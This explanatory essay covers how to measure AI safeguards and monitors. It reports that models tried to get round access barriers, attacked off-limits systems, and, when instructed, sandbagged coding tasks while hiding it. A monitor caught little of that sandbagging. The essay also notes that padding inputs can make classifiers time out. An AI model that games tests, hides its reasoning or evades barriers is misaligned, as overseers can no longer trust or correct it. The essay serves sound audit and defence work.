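Many results in the Astra card describe the model without the monitors that normally surround it. OpenAI says its main jailbreak evaluation measures only "one layer of robustness" in its safeguards.

| Test | Were production safeguards running? |
|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult prompts from production | No |
| Fixed and multi-turn jailbreak attacks | No |
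| Respecting denied commands, warnings and off-limits systems | No |
| Biology refusals in OpenAI's own test | No, model responses only |
| SecureBio's biology requests | Yes |
| Automated searches for biology and cyber jailbreaks | Yes |
| Jailbreak testing by four private organisations | Yes |

Developers can test a model alone to find out whether its training improved. In one test of how models respond to barriers such as "access denied" errors, Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that production controls would plausibly stop many of these attempts, so neither figure estimates how often such attempts would succeed in a deployed product.

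The tests with safeguards running come closer to the deployed system, but some don't produce a rate. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. Readers can't calculate a miss rate from either result without the number of independent attempts and a description of how varied they were.

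Astra's results also include a small ablation, which shows how much a safeguard's benefit depends on the model. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes by more than half, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's by only about an eighth, from 3.4% to 3.0%. An engineer who had measured the policy only on Sol would have overestimated its benefit on Astra.

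### What half as many flags could mean

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the launch, calls Astra better aligned partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Flags can fall without any improvement in behaviour if a monitor becomes less sensitive, so the lower count alone does not show that Astra behaves better.

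The comparison used 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had both models produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

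Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than Sol, which received 73 (0.135%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

But Astra's lower flag rate could still come from the monitor. If every flag was correct and the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would produce this result by being 47% as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's, for example by catching 42% of Astra's serious misbehaviour and 90% of Sol's. A few dozen false flags in 54,000 tasks would also be enough to change the comparison substantially.

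This possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this comparison by judging the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working, and Astra writes shorter chains of thought that more often leave out incriminating information. In separate tests, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions was generally worse at recognising what Astra was doing than what Sol was doing. When it saw only the actions, however, the monitor did better on Astra.

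The monitor's loss of sensitivity seems to depend on the kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack an off-limits system, a monitor with full access caught every successful attack. When it instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of the production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases. A deliberately poor answer looks much like an honest mistake. Most of OpenAI's examples of level 3 misbehaviour are, like a break-in, visible in the actions themselves, so the loss of sensitivity at that level may be fairly small.

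OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved better because it recognised the test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation, although a model that writes down less of its reasoning could recognise a test without showing it. The check doesn't address the monitor's sensitivity.

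Flags for searching for credentials became more common with Astra, which would be surprising if the monitor had simply become less sensitive to everything. But flags fell in other categories, including deception and concealed uncertainty, where a monitor most needs to see the model's reasoning.

The strongest evidence for a real improvement comes from tests that measured what the models did. Astra tried to get round fewer barriers and caused fewer harmful outcomes in the office tasks, and both differences were larger than the difference in flags. These tests used other situations, many designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they can't confirm the 53% figure. Astra still misbehaves in some settings. When UK AISI gave it difficult simulated hacking tasks without saying whether the internet was off limits, it attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs.

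The reduction in visible, serious misbehaviour seems more likely to be real than purely apparent, but its size is uncertain. Reviewers could test this by reading unflagged tasks from both models without knowing which model produced them. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor missed the difference, about 39 of Astra's 54,184 unflagged tasks would be missed cases. Reviewers would have to read about 4,200 of those tasks at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known misbehaviour in both models' transcripts would require far fewer reviews, provided the planted cases resembled the real ones.

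### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints. The article itself doesn't specify what counts as an error or which denominator to use.

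These choices can matter more than the quality of the tool. Imagine a platform with 500 million posts, 2 million of which break its rules. Its automated filter removes 1 million posts, 80,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 50,000 removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts, all of which it had wrongly removed.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals among acceptable posts | 80,000 / 498 million | 0.016% |
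| Restored posts among removals | 20,000 / 1 million | 2% |
| Wrong removals among all removals | 80,000 / 1 million | 8% |
| Restored posts among appeals | 20,000 / 50,000 | 40% |
| Missed posts among those that break the rules | 1.08 million / 2 million | 54% |

The first row is the false positive rate, the third is one minus PPV, and the last is one minus sensitivity. The two rows based on restored posts are the easiest to calculate because they need no extra labelling, but they rely on appeal outcomes to determine which removals were wrong. In this example, they miss the three quarters of wrongly removed posts that nobody successfully appealed.

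One advantage of appeals as a reference standard is that the Act doesn't allow platforms to decide them by automated means alone, so the filter can't be the only check on its own decisions. But users choose which removals to challenge, so the restoration rate also depends on how many people appeal. If a platform made its appeal form harder to find and half as many people appealed with the same success rate, restored posts would fall from 2% of removals to 1%, even though the filter hadn't changed.

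Appeals also provide little information about misses. People who report a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, but these complaints cover only posts that somebody reported. To compare two platforms, a reader would need the same unit, denominator and reference standard for both, along with a random sample of the posts that each filter left alone.

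## How an audit separates component results from system results

An auditor with access to a service can learn much that a transparency report leaves out, because the auditor chooses the cases, knows which are harmful, and can record both what each component did with a case and whether the service stopped it. These results are different, but companies often quote one component's performance as if it were the whole service's.

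### Four mistaken inferences

Suppose a company runs detectors A (sensitivity 95%) and B (sensitivity 90%) and announces that its monitoring catches 95% of harmful exchanges, which is the sensitivity of A alone. The pair's sensitivity is at most 90% if both detectors must flag an exchange (the AND rule) and at least 95% if one flag is enough (the OR rule). Sensitivity is also only the share of harmful exchanges that are flagged, and the service may not have acted on every flag.

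Multiplying two detectors' miss rates gives the share of harmful exchanges that get past both only if the rates refer to the same target condition and the misses are independent. Otherwise, a company whose detectors have miss rates of 5% and 10% can't multiply them to claim that only 0.5% of harmful exchanges get past both.

A guard model's benchmark score is also a poor measure of protection. If the protected model would answer only 10% of harmful prompts without a guard, a guard that catches 95% of all harmful prompts could still miss half of the ones the model would answer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari say of their own guardrail that strong prompt classification does not by itself establish how a filter changes the complete system.

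People also mistake tests of an unguarded model for estimates of the risk from the guarded service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project overview, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on human performance. If an unguarded model gives harmful help on 70% of requests, that shows what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. It helps estimate the harm from a miss, but it doesn't show how often attackers get past the safeguards.

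### The claim, the versions and the routes

An audit starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "The service stops at least 90% of responses that give harmful biological help before the user receives them." This claim specifies the target condition, the unit, the action and the deadline. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK's AISI in February 2025, recommends that developers start in a similar way, by turning a policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must meet, and by stating which attackers they have in mind and what they assume.

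The auditor then records the version of every model and detector, each threshold, and the rule that combines the verdicts. Nobody should change any of these until the test ends. Otherwise different cases will be tested on different versions of the system, or the developer may pick whichever threshold happened to do best on the test cases.

Auditors next map every route by which a request can reach the model and a response can reach a user. These might include a chat app, an API, an overnight batch service, and a partner's platform with its own settings. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting safeguards for each major deployment configuration, because developers may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

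Small gaps in coverage matter a lot when the detectors are good. If a pipeline misses 3% of the harmful exchanges on the routes it covers, and 3% of all harmful exchanges arrive by a route that skips it, the overall miss rate is 5.9%, nearly double the pipeline's own rate. An attacker who discovers the unfiltered route will probably send everything through it, so the route's share of ordinary traffic is a poor measure of the risk.

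The map also has to show what happens when a component gives no verdict. Suppose A and B form an AND pipeline with independent errors, and B doesn't return a verdict in time on 1% of exchanges. If the service treats a missing verdict as "no flag", those exchanges go through regardless of A's verdict. If it treats a missing verdict as a flag, the outcome depends on A alone, which wrongly flags 10% of the harmless exchanges among them. This raises the pipeline's false positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

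Timeouts may not be random either. If long inputs take longer to classify, an attacker could pad a request until the classifier times out. The auditor can check this in a test environment by slowing down or switching off one component at a time and sending known harmful cases through the system. This test may also expose infrastructure bugs like the ones that worked as jailbreaks at Anthropic.

### Running the same cases through every stage

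The auditor now sends seeded harmful cases through the live pipeline, along with a sample of ordinary exchanges to measure how often the service interferes with harmless use. For each case, the auditor records whether and when the content reached the user.

A live run doesn't show how every component would handle every case, because a case that one component stops never reaches the later ones. So the auditor runs the same cases again in a closed test environment, with every detector on and none allowed to block. The model has to answer prompts that the input filter would normally stop, so that the output classifier has responses to classify. If the subject is dangerous, the auditor has to keep those answers secure.

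Cognetti and Krishnamachari built a record like this. Their original tiered pipeline needed output review for only 79 responses, but they scored all 774 that their detector had not counted as refusals. Those included 481 responses to prompts that the input gate would have blocked outright. Because they stored the responses and scores, they could work out what the pipeline would have done under any combination of thresholds without running the model again.

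An auditor can check the live run and the full record against each other. If the recorded verdicts imply that the pipeline should have flagged 880 cases, but the live pipeline flagged only 850, the detectors may be fine. The auditor should look for timeouts, a filter that logs without blocking, or a server still running an old version. Some of the gap could also be chance, because many models can give different answers to the same input.

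The same case can get different results on different runs, which is a reason to run each case more than once. Suppose 3% of cases get through in a single run. That run can't show whether every case has a 3% chance of getting through on each try, or whether the same 3% always get through and the others never do. An attacker who tries ten times has a 26% chance of getting through at least once in the first situation, but gains nothing by retrying in the second.

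### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor seeds 1,000 harmful cases and gets these verdicts from A and B:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 880 | 70 | 950 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The totals match the detectors' known sensitivities of 95% and 90%, so testing each detector separately would reveal nothing new. If their errors were independent, both detectors would flag 855 cases and both would miss five. In this audit, both flag 880 and both miss 30. The pipeline therefore misses six times as many harmful cases under the OR rule as predicted from the component figures, and flags 25 more than predicted under the AND rule.

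B catches 90% of all the harmful cases but only 40% of those that A misses (20 of 50), so it is a much weaker backup for A than the 90% figure suggests.

The auditor also runs 100,000 ordinary exchanges through both detectors. Detector A flags 10,000 and detector B flags 1,000, again as expected. They have 300 flagged exchanges in common, compared with the roughly 100 expected if the detectors were independent.

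Finally, under the AND rule the service sends flagged exchanges to human reviewers, who have to act before the user receives the response. They do so for 80% of the flagged harmful cases, so the service stops 704 of the 1,000. The report could set out the results like this:

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval | Count if A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeded harmful cases** | | | | |
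| A flags | 950 of 1,000 | 95.0% | 93.5% to 96.2% | |
| B flags | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.0% to 91.7% | |
| B flags what A missed | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% | 45 |
| OR: neither flags | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 4.3% | 5 |
| AND: both flag | 880 of 1,000 | 88.0% | 85.8% to 89.9% | 855 |
| AND: reviewers stop in time | 704 of 1,000 | 70.4% | 67.5% to 73.1% | 684 |
| **Ordinary exchanges** | | | | |
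| OR: either flags | 10,700 of 100,000 | 10.7% | 10.5% to 10.9% | about 10,900 |
| AND: both flag | 300 of 100,000 | 0.30% | 0.27% to 0.34% | about 100 |

Above the table, the auditor would list the claim, the versions, the thresholds, the dates and the routes tested. The claim here was that the service stops at least 90% of harmful responses. It is false by a wide margin under AND, even though each detector reaches 90% on its own.

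These intervals treat the 1,000 cases as independent, so they should be wider if the auditor wrote many cases from a few templates. When comparing detectors, the auditor should also account for both having judged the same cases. Cognetti and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their intervals ignore this pairing. Here A catches 50 more cases than B, a difference of five percentage points. Treating the results as two separate samples gives an interval of 2.7 to 7.3 points, and pairing the results by case narrows it to 3.2 to 6.8.

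The auditor can calculate the ablations from the same record. Under OR, removing B would raise the misses from 30 to 50, and removing A would raise them to 100. Under AND, removing B would raise the harmful cases flagged from 880 to 950, but it would also raise the flags per 100,000 ordinary exchanges from 300 to 10,000. The auditor should still repeat the important ablations live, in case one component depends on another's output, as SAFESHIELD's output check depended on the retrieved documents.

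### When reviewers can't keep up

Of the 296 harmful cases that got through under AND, 120 were missed by at least one detector, and 176 were flagged by both but not acted on in time. Perfect detectors with the same reviewers would have stopped 800 cases, compared with 880 for perfect review with the same detectors. The company would therefore gain more from fixing the review than from buying a better classifier, and it could not have learned this from either detector's score.

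The detectors may also be why the reviewers are late. Suppose the service handles a million exchanges a day and its reviewers can deal with 2,400 flags in time. The company expected 1,085 flags a day, based on the component figures and the independence assumption, so its team looked more than twice as large as necessary. But the audited rate of 0.30% produces 3,000 flags a day, and the reviewers reach only 80% of them in time. The false alarms that A and B share have therefore made the service miss harmful cases that both detectors caught.

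Switching to OR would produce about 107,000 flags a day, and reviewers taking them in random order would reach 2.2% of them. They would stop about 22 of the 1,000 seeded cases, even though the detectors would flag 970. If reviewers first read the exchanges that both detectors flagged, they would again stop about 704.

An audit can overload the reviewers too. If the auditor sends all 1,000 seeded cases on one day, the queue grows from 3,000 flags to 3,880. The reviewers then reach only 62% of them, and the measured result falls from 704 to about 544. Reviewers might also become more alert, because about one flagged case in four would be harmful that day instead of the usual one in 34. Spreading the cases over 40 days adds only 22 flags a day and largely avoids both problems.

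Reviewers can also read a harmful exchange in time and wrongly clear it. The auditor should record each decision separately from the time it took, because hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't improve reviewers' judgement. The seeded cases should also arrive at all hours. If reviewers work only during the day, an average of 80% could mean that they catch nearly all the daytime cases in time and none of the night-time ones.

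### Retesting after a change

An audit describes one version of the pipeline, but if the auditor keeps a full record of verdicts, a small change may not require a full new test. If the developer changes only B's threshold and the auditor stored B's scores, recalculating the table is enough. If the developer replaces the model, the input filter's verdicts on the same prompts remain valid, but the output classifier has to judge new responses. If the reviewers' shifts change, all the detector results remain valid, but the figure of 704 is out of date.

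The pipeline can also get worse when nobody has changed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues that developers should verify their safeguards over time because new methods of attack can appear even if the model's capabilities stay the same. The auditor needs to write some new test cases for each round. Once developers have seen the old cases and fixed the failures, good results on them are weak evidence of how the pipeline handles other attacks.

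### Equal error rates and unequal treatment

A company that tests each stage on harmless exchanges from two groups of users, and finds the same false positive rate for both, can't conclude that its service treats the groups equally. Suppose two stages each wrongly flag 10% of the harmless exchanges from each group. If the stages' errors are independent for group X but coincide for group Y, perhaps because both detectors mistake the same slang for threats, the system as a whole can have different false positive rates for the two groups.

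| | Each stage alone | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X (independent errors) | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Group Y (coinciding errors) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under AND, the service wrongly flags group Y ten times as often as group X. Under OR, it wrongly flags group X more often. An auditor who tested the stages on separate samples would find the same 10% false positive rate for both groups at both stages.

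Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this problem in general and concluded that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot safely establish that the system is fair or that it is unfair. In their example, everyone in one group of applicants has a 75% chance of acceptance. In the other group, half the members have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, the success rates become 93.75% for the first group and 87.5% for the second.

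Neither stage in this example is biased. The gap appears because the second group mixes easy and hard cases, which also makes detectors dependent. Dwork and Ilvento point out that applying twice brought all the individuals closer together, and they regard forcing the group averages to match here as satisfying a technicality. An auditor who finds a gap between groups therefore still has to find its cause. But under AND, a tenfold difference in wrongful flags is a burden on harmless users whatever its cause.

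Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of each outcome. Combining decisions can violate this requirement even when each decision meets it. Suppose a detector counts as fair if the rates at which it flags any two harmless users differ by at most five percentage points. Two independent detectors that each flag one user 5% of the time and the other 10% both meet this limit. If the system flags a user whenever either detector does, the rates become 9.75% and 19%, and the difference of more than nine points exceeds the limit.

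Stages that each treat two groups unequally can also form a system that treats them equally. Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 20% of one group and 5% of the other, the second stage does the reverse, and their errors are independent within each group. An AND rule, which flags only what both stages flag, then wrongly flags 1% of each group. An auditor who rejected this pipeline because of its first stage would be judging the system by its components, as would one who approved a pipeline because its stages looked fair.

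In Ge's cascade of language-model judges with GPT-4o-mini as the second judge, benign English actions were wrongly blocked 3.5 times as often as benign Chinese ones. The predicted ratio, assuming the judges were independent, was 2.6.

The remedy is to calculate the final action's error rates separately for each group, using the same record of cases. The choice of groups matters, because equal averages can hide a badly treated subgroup. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that bids more for women's attention to even out who sees its adverts, but still fails to reach mothers because a seller of household goods outbids it. A monitor could similarly have equal error rates for two languages and still refuse most of the biologists who write in one of them.

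### What STARD-AI and the UK principles require

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni et al., 2025) is a detailed standard for what medical researchers should report when they measure how well an AI system diagnoses disease. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process behind it, and it adds or modifies 18 items relative to the 2015 version.

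Many of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* carry over to AI monitors. Researchers report the software version, the cut-offs and whether they chose them in advance, how the test fits into a workflow, and how they handled missing or indeterminate results, which for a monitor would include timeouts. They also give a diagram of how participants moved through the study, a table of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, and any fairness analysis. One item covers whether the system's outputs are stored and can be audited.

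The checklist refers throughout to a single "index test". One researcher could treat a whole pipeline as the index test and report the 704 without figures for A or B. Another could test A alone and report the 95%. Both could complete every item on the checklist. The second researcher would have to describe A's place in the workflow, which should at least warn readers that other stages exist, but the checklist has no item for the stages' joint results.

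AISI's principles instead help a developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough. They have five steps, in which the developer states its requirements, describes its safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The description covers safeguards that stop harmful behaviour, safeguards that keep attackers out, and measures that keep both effective over time.

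| | STARD-AI | UK principles |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Complete reporting of an accuracy study | Judging whether safeguards meet stated requirements |
| Components | No separate items; one stage can be the index test | Developer lists its safeguards and may test them individually |
| Whole system | Can be the index test | Developer may red-team all safeguards together |
| Results against true status | Table and confidence intervals | Not among the five steps |
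| Later changes | No item on retesting | Regular reassessment |

AISI accepts red-teaming of "either all safeguards combined or individual components" as evidence, and it recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence. The five steps AISI outlines don't call for recording every component's verdict on the same cases, so a developer could follow them using component tests alone and then have to guess how the results combine. An audit would benefit from using STARD-AI's reporting rules and AISI's steps for requirements and reassessment, and from recording every component's verdict on each case, which neither calls for.

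### Whether the full test is worth its cost

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) suggests testing components separately, because evaluating all safeguards at once is often difficult in practice, and then combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. The post accompanies *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer could use such an estimate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Fanshawe and colleagues similarly warn that the resources needed to study a full diagnostic pathway may be prohibitive.

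An end-to-end result also gives little information about causes. Someone who knew only that 296 of 1,000 harmful cases got through could not tell whether the company needed better detectors, more reviewers or a filter on a route it had overlooked.

Recording every stage on shared cases answers both objections fairly well, because it explains the 296 and requires only modest extra computing. Using the earlier figures, running both detectors on the 1,000 seeded cases takes 11,000 units of computing, compared with about two million for screening a day's traffic in series. Running both on the 100,000 ordinary exchanges takes 1.1 million units, about half a day's screening, and a smaller sample would take less. Much of the remaining expense is in writing harmful cases and having experts confirm them, which component tests also require.

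Fixed test cases have a serious limitation, because real attackers adapt. Component tests have an advantage here, because red-teamers with direct access to the second stage can look for its weaknesses without having to get past the first stage. But only attacks on the combined system can show how long it takes to get past both stages. Suppose red-teamers need 10 hours to find a way past stage A alone and 20 hours to find one past stage B alone. If the trick that beats B also beats A, an attacker needs 20 hours for both. If each stage needs its own trick, the total is about 30 hours, and if the tricks interfere with each other, it could be far more.

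When nobody can run a joint test, the developer should report a range of estimates for the combined system. Fanshawe and colleagues suggest calculating these at several levels of correlation. For A and B under OR, a correlation of 0.25 among harmful cases implies 21 misses in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.5 implies 38, so the range would have included the 30 found in the audit. The range can still miss the observed result. For the faecal tests, even an assumed correlation of 0.75 gave a combined sensitivity of 92.2%, above the 90.0% observed in the ten cancer patients, partly because the calculation also assumed that the repeat test was as sensitive as the first.

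Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Companies' own auditors may not make up for this. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and gave seven 0% for involving internal audit, although a company may do more in practice than its framework promises.

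An auditor who can use only the public product can run the live test and count what gets through. The company could then look up the same cases in its logs and share each component's verdict without giving the auditor access to the detectors. The auditor can compare the logs with the answers the product gave. If the log shows a block on a case where the auditor received a full answer, either the log is wrong or the block did not take effect.
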